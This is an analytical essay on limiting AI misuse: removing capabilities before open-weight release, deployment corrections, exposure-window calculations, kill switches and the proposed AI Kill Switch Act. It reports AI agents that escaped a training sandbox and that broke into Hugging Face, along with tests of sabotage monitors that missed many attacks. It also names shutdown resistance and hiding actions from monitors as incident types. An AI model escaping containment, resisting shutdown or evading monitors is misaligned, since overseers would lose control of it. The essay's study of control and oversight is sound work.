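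Researchers have tried to make this retraining fail. While training the model, they repeatedly simulate an attacker's attempt to restore the ability, then adjust the weights to make the attempt less successful. The developer has to guess how attackers will train the model and how much computing power they will use. No major open-weight developer is known to rely on this method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats managing the risks of open-weight models as a field with many unsolved problems.

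Leaving the knowledge out from the start has worked better in experiments. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a user with the right documents could get around part of the protection without retraining.

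None of these methods helps with copies that people already have. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that its model can help make a toxin. The developer retrains its own copy until the ability is gone and uploads the new version. The earlier downloads have no connection to this version, so they don't change. Many users will switch, but anyone who wants help with the toxin will keep the old version.

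### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removal before release with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. For the first days, the model was available only through Moonshot's own services, and the company set a deadline of 4 November for publishing the weights. Until it published them, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model completely.

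*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains how Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability. Moonshot had noticed the ability growing as training continued, though it says it hadn't set out to teach the model to hack. It traced the growth to security material in a general training dataset and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

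Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the older K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

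The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3} \approx 0.17$$

This may understate the effect, because a test on which a model scores 90 percent has few hard tasks that can distinguish two strong models. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the increase may matter little to an attacker who can run the model many times.

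So much of the hacking ability probably survived because hacking overlaps heavily with programming. A model that can read a large program, find mistakes and write working code already has most of what it needs to exploit a flaw. Moonshot also started from K3, which had some of these skills. Knowledge of dangerous biology may be easier to leave out, because a developer can remove much of it without making the model worse at ordinary work.

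The removal also made little difference to what attackers could download. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so an attacker could use that instead. But with the security material left in, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model. Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and these figures are consistent with that aim. It also said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, but Maier points out that outsiders can't check a comparison on a private test.

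### The case for open weights

One reason to want a copy of a model's weights is that nobody else can recall it. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order from a foreign government. For this reason, some governments became more interested in open weights after the June shutdown. The hospital would have much less security if a regulator could make its copy expire.

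Open weights can also help defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) later reported that the agent was an OpenAI model. Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

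Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business depends on sharing models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. A closed provider could also have approved Hugging Face for security work in advance. But many small organisations won't think to apply until they are under attack, and they can use a model on their own machines without waiting for approval.

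Outside researchers also benefit, because they can examine the weights directly and repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change or retire a hosted one. Government testers don't always need a public release, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that British and American institutes assessed K3. Independent researchers without government connections can test K3.1 Pro themselves once they have its weights. They still can't check how much the removal achieved, because Moonshot didn't release the version that scored 90.5 percent.

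## How should a deployment plan allow for what cannot be taken back?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them, so plans for withdrawal are mostly about hosted models. The published plans cover in detail how to stop the service but contain little about what users have already taken from it by then. A rough calculation can fill part of that gap. For misuse by customers, it usually shows that detecting the problem sooner helps more than being able to shut off access faster.

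### Deployment corrections

In the fullest proposal, from 2023, O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions that a developer imposes on a model after release "deployment corrections". The developer can block particular users, serve only an approved list, cap how often people may use the model, filter its answers, remove a feature, forbid risky uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. If someone used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the developer might keep the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it and move everyone else back to the previous version.

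Most of the work comes before anything goes wrong. The developer decides what evidence would trigger each restriction and who may order it, and arranges backup systems with customers that can't do without the model. It then monitors use, imposes a restriction when its trigger is met, and afterwards repairs the model and studies what it missed. In one invented scenario, a model begins hijacking other users' requests while the chief executive is asleep. The head of security consults the plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission.

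A model gets harder to withdraw as customers depend on it more. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, before other businesses had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that runs inside many other products, because customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will object. Anthropic's users also had Fable for only three days, so the June shutdown is weak evidence of how hard it would be to withdraw a model that people have used for a year.

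In 2024 Kembery and Reed proposed that companies also publish how they decide on access. A company would commit to conditions for widening and rolling back each form of access, and would grant a new form only after making a clear case that it was safe. If the evidence was uncertain, the company could first run a long trial on a closely monitored interface.

Neither proposal deals properly with transferred knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues admit that once a user has received a pathogen design and circulated it widely, the company has failed to contain that incident, though new restrictions may prevent a repeat. Their follow-up stage covers the model, the customers and the company's own lessons, but has no step for finding out what users still hold. Kembery and Reed warn about access that a company can't retract, but their example is downloadable weights. By that standard, access through a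 chat window counts as reversible, even though the company can't take back the answers people have saved.

### How much transfers before the cut-off?

What users take before a cut-off depends on how fast they take it and how long they have. If they take useful things at a steady rate $r$, then

$$\text{taken by cut-off} = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{enforce}})$$

The three times add up to the exposure window. Counting from release, the company has to notice the problem, choose what to do about it, and then do it. At some later date,

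$$\text{capability later} = u \times \text{taken by cut-off} + S$$

Here $u$ is the share that is still useful and $S$ is what former users can get from substitutes. The term before the plus sign is residual capability.

Suppose some users find a jailbreak on the day of release and obtain four working exploits a day, each for a different secret flaw. (All numbers here are invented.) The company takes 20 days to notice, four to decide and one to cut the users off, so they end up with 100 exploits. Six months later, repairs have made all but 20 useless.

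Suppose instead that the jailbreak lets people learn a dangerous laboratory technique, and four people a day become able to perform it without the model. After the same 25 days, 100 people can perform it, and 90 of them still can six months later.

| What the company changes | Exploits or trained people at cut-off | Exploits still useful after six months | People still able after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
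| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Notices in 10 days instead of 20 | 60 | 12 | 54 |
| Decides in 2 days instead of 4 | 92 | 18 | 83 |
| Enforces in 35 seconds instead of a day | 96 | 19 | 86 |
| Halves the rate of transfer | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Searches its logs and reports the flaws, so that only 5 percent stay useful | 100 | 5 | 90 |

Each day saved, at any step, prevents four exploits or keeps four people from being trained. Detection deserves the most attention in this example because it takes the most time. Near-instant enforcement would prevent only four of the 100. Reporting the flaws does more about the exploits than any other change in the table, but it does nothing about the trained people.

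The steady rate is the weakest assumption. A recipe for a toxin can transfer in a single answer, so a cut-off on day 15 may be as useless as one on day 25. The timing could matter much more for a skill that takes practice. If each person needed 15 days of practice and four people started every day, about 40 would have finished by day 25 and almost nobody by day 15. Noticing ten days sooner would then prevent nearly all of the harm.

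Substitutes can also matter more than every other factor. If an open-weight model lets the same users find one new flaw each day after the cut-off, they will find about 180 more in six months, compared with the 20 they still know about from the original model.

Stopping an AI system can take much longer than detecting a problem with it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that got out of a training sandbox on 20 September and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the staff member could have halted the run within 35 seconds of acknowledging the alert, the agent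 would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 162.

A fast halt helps against an agent like this because the agent does harm by continuing to act. Fable's timing was more like the invented example. The exposure had lasted days and the switch-off took hours, so an instant switch-off would have changed little.

### Letting less transfer

Offering a new model to a tenth as many users seems to cut the rate of transfer by nine-tenths. In the example, users would take 10 exploits in 25 days instead of 100. But this assumes that the company still notices the problem in 20 days. If it notices only after a certain number of incidents, a tenth of the users will take ten times as long to cause them. Detection would then take 200 days, and users would have 82 exploits by the cut-off:

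$$0.4 \times (200 + 4 + 1) = 82$$

A small release needs closer monitoring of each user, as in Kembery and Reed's trial. Otherwise the company mostly spreads the same loss over a longer period.

Vetting reduces the rate by keeping out people who are likely to misuse the model, but is weaker against stolen accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company facing a wave of jailbreaks considers keeping service for its approved customers but decides to cut them off too, because attackers could break into their accounts and carry on.

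Limits on volume work best when the danger comes from quantity. Distilling a model takes a great many answers, and so does scanning thousands of programs for flaws. No limit that leaves the model usable will stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. A limit on each account also does little against a reseller with 20,000 accounts, unless the company can tell that the accounts belong together.

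If access expires by default, as a short-lived website certificate does, there is a limit on how long misuse can continue even if the company never notices it. If access in the example lapsed after 14 days and the misusers failed the renewal check, they would leave with 56 exploits. But if the check only confirmed that their payment card still worked, they would keep access until day 25.

For a lasting skill or a recipe that nobody can patch, the company has little protection beyond these limits and the model's own safeguards. If one leaked answer would do unacceptable harm, a plan shouldn't count the ability to switch the model off as protection against that harm.

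### Making what users took less useful

To report the flaws that users found, a company needs a record of them. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days, which would cover the whole 25-day window in the example. If a company instead took 45 days to notice the misuse and deleted records after 30, it would have nothing from the first 15 days, when users obtained 60 exploits. It would also lose another day of records for each day its managers spent deciding what to do. A company should therefore keep logs for longer than it could realistically take to detect misuse, and stop deleting relevant ones at the first credible alert.

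Keeping logs longer reduces the privacy of everyone whose ordinary conversations are in them. It also gives thieves more reason to break in, because the logs contain the exploits too.

Defenders can also repair software flaws before most people get the model, which is the idea behind Project Glasswing. Later users can't exploit a flaw that the target has already fixed, even if they jailbreak the model. Anthropic has promised to take part in a clearinghouse that the government is setting up for software flaws, which could help get reports to the right people. But Glasswing members found thousands of flaws, and software makers may not be able to keep up with the repairs. A developer would need to base the timing of its wider release on how many important repairs people have installed, rather than on how many flaws have been found.

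Having a fallback model ready for dependent users can speed up the decision to withdraw the current one. A manager who knows that hospitals can move to an older model within an hour can act on weaker evidence than one who expects wards to stop working. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts should require critical customers to have a fallback, which could be ordinary software or human staff.

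The fallback model also has to be safe in the same respect. Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable's filter blocks, could find the flaws in Amazon's report too. That is tolerable for minor flaws that many models can find. If the danger were more serious, the company might have to withdraw Opus 4.8 as well.

### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI has focused on stopping its own models during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a job needs authorisation each time it asks a model for more output. Once the monitoring system marks the job for termination, the server refuses its requests, though this can take up to 35 seconds because servers briefly store earlier authorisations.

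If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all the jobs it covers. Most browser makers rejected this hard-fail approach for website certificates because it would have locked out their users. OpenAI can accept it more easily because a failure interrupts only its own research. Customers' requests go through a different system with its own emergency procedures, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them.

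OpenAI has also tried to shorten the time it takes to decide whether to pause an agent. When a monitor reports that an agent may be doing something dangerous, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a sensible default because the agent is paused if staff hesitate.

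Detection may still be the weak point, because cutting off access faster doesn't help against an attack the company never detects. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitors missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The test covered sabotage by the model itself, so monitors for customer misuse may do better or worse.

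Anthropic's proposed way of scoring jailbreaks could help companies decide sooner. Its four criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could learn the technique. Anthropic says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst kind. Usefully, a jailbreak scores low if weaker models can already do the same thing. But the score doesn't include how many people have already used the jailbreak or what they have saved.

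Other measures act before users have access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Anthropic went further and paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

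| Measure | Effect on the service | Effect on what users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day data retention | None | Could reveal saved exploits, if someone searches the data and warns the software makers |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Keeps new frontier models from the public | Prevents transfer from those models while the pause lasts |
| OpenAI's 35-second halt | Stops research jobs | None for customers |
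| OpenAI's staged reviews | Can delay or narrow a release | Prevent transfer if reviewers find the danger in time |
| Vetted cyber programmes | Keep the strongest abilities for approved users | Reduce the number of risky users, but approved users keep what they learn |

Anthropic's pause does the most to limit residual capability because the public can't keep anything from a model it has never used. But the pause doesn't affect models that are already available, and it is less useful if a rival releases something equivalent. Data retention is the only measure in the table that can help after knowledge has transferred, and it helps only if someone acts on the data.

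### The AI Kill Switch Act

The best-known American proposal for a mandatory kill switch, H.R. 9917, responds to AI agents that escape. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and moved around the internet unchecked for four days. Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July.

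The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a hosted AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down and to suspend individual accounts that looked suspicious. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a "deployment-corrections framework" of milder steps, such as moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, so the bill makes some allowance for customers' dependence on the system.

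The Secretary of Homeland Security's emergency power would suit an escaped agent much better than a customer who has learned something dangerous, because the Secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. A user saving attack code probably wouldn't count until someone had used the code to do enormous harm.

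The bill would require a company that receives an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of how the system ran). This requirement comes closer than any other part of the bill to dealing with residual capability. If the telemetry included users' conversations, investigators could find out what users had obtained from the model. But the bill doesn't define "telemetry", and it doesn't require anyone to search the records for exploits or warn the makers of the affected software. The company might also have deleted the important records before the order arrived.

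Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act could help defenders a little more, because developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days. H.R. 9917 allows 15 days for its own incident reports. At the example's rate of four exploits a day, users could take 32 more in the extra eight days if the misuse was still going on.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. The fines would make open defiance expensive, but they wouldn't ensure that the switch was designed well enough to work.

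CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory kill switch would give attackers a weakness to exploit, and that banks and power grids would be exposed to it once they relied on AI agents. It compares the switch to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access a year later.

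The comparison is weaker for hosted models than the article suggests, because their providers can already refuse every request. Anthropic did so in June without a kill-switch law. But someone who took control of a company's shutdown system could cut off all its customers at once. A design like Control Room, which refuses everything when it breaks down, would be a bad choice for a model that helps run a power grid.

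CyberScoop also objects that the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face. The exemption may be narrower than it sounds, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied.

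People also disagree about who should control the switch, and Klaassen and Frazier think lawmakers have left this unclear. Stan reports that Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, and that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to test it regularly. Regular tests are a good idea whoever controls the switch, because OpenAI didn't discover that its automatic stop didn't work until it needed it.

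### Honest users and nervous customers

A complete shutdown cuts off harmless users along with dangerous ones. In June, Anthropic's honest users lost access to Fable for 18 days because a handful of researchers had found a jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues warn that sudden withdrawal could cause deaths in some industries. They recommend using narrower restrictions where possible and warning safety-critical customers first.

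If a company acts on weak evidence of misuse, it will interrupt honest customers more often, and the false alarms may lead its staff to ignore alerts. If it waits for strong evidence, misusers get more time. A company can ease this conflict by taking small steps first. It might slow down a suspicious account on weak evidence, suspend it if more evidence appears, and withdraw the whole model only if it can't separate the misuse from ordinary work.

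A company also has reason to delay withdrawing a model because customers may move to a less cautious rival and never return. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do. They also want contracts to make exceptions for safety withdrawals, so that developers don't put a dangerous model back online to keep a promise of uninterrupted service. Both ideas would make withdrawal cheaper for the company, but they wouldn't help customers whose work has stopped.

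Some customers fear that a provider will use its control for other purposes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no kill switch for the models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

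The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company without a remote off switch can still influence a model, for example through how it trains the next version. Proving that it has no such switch may therefore not reassure a customer who distrusts the company.

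The case is imperfect evidence that customers fear withdrawal, because it began as a dispute over how the military could use Claude. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If that court was right, the government may have cited security partly as an excuse. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

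Even so, the Pentagon's stated worry is reasonable for any customer that can't tolerate an interruption. An army would not want a supplier to be able to stop its planning software during an operation. CyberScoop expects foreign governments to worry, as several European politicians did in June, about relying on American models that Washington can order offline.

A provider can reassure such customers by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify withdrawal, how much notice it would give and which fallback they could use. For an on-site model, it could even give the customer sole control over switching it off. But every limit on the provider's power to withdraw a model also applies when the model really is dangerous. A licence that lapsed after six months would give the Pentagon plenty of time to find another model, but it could also leave a dangerous one running for most of that time.
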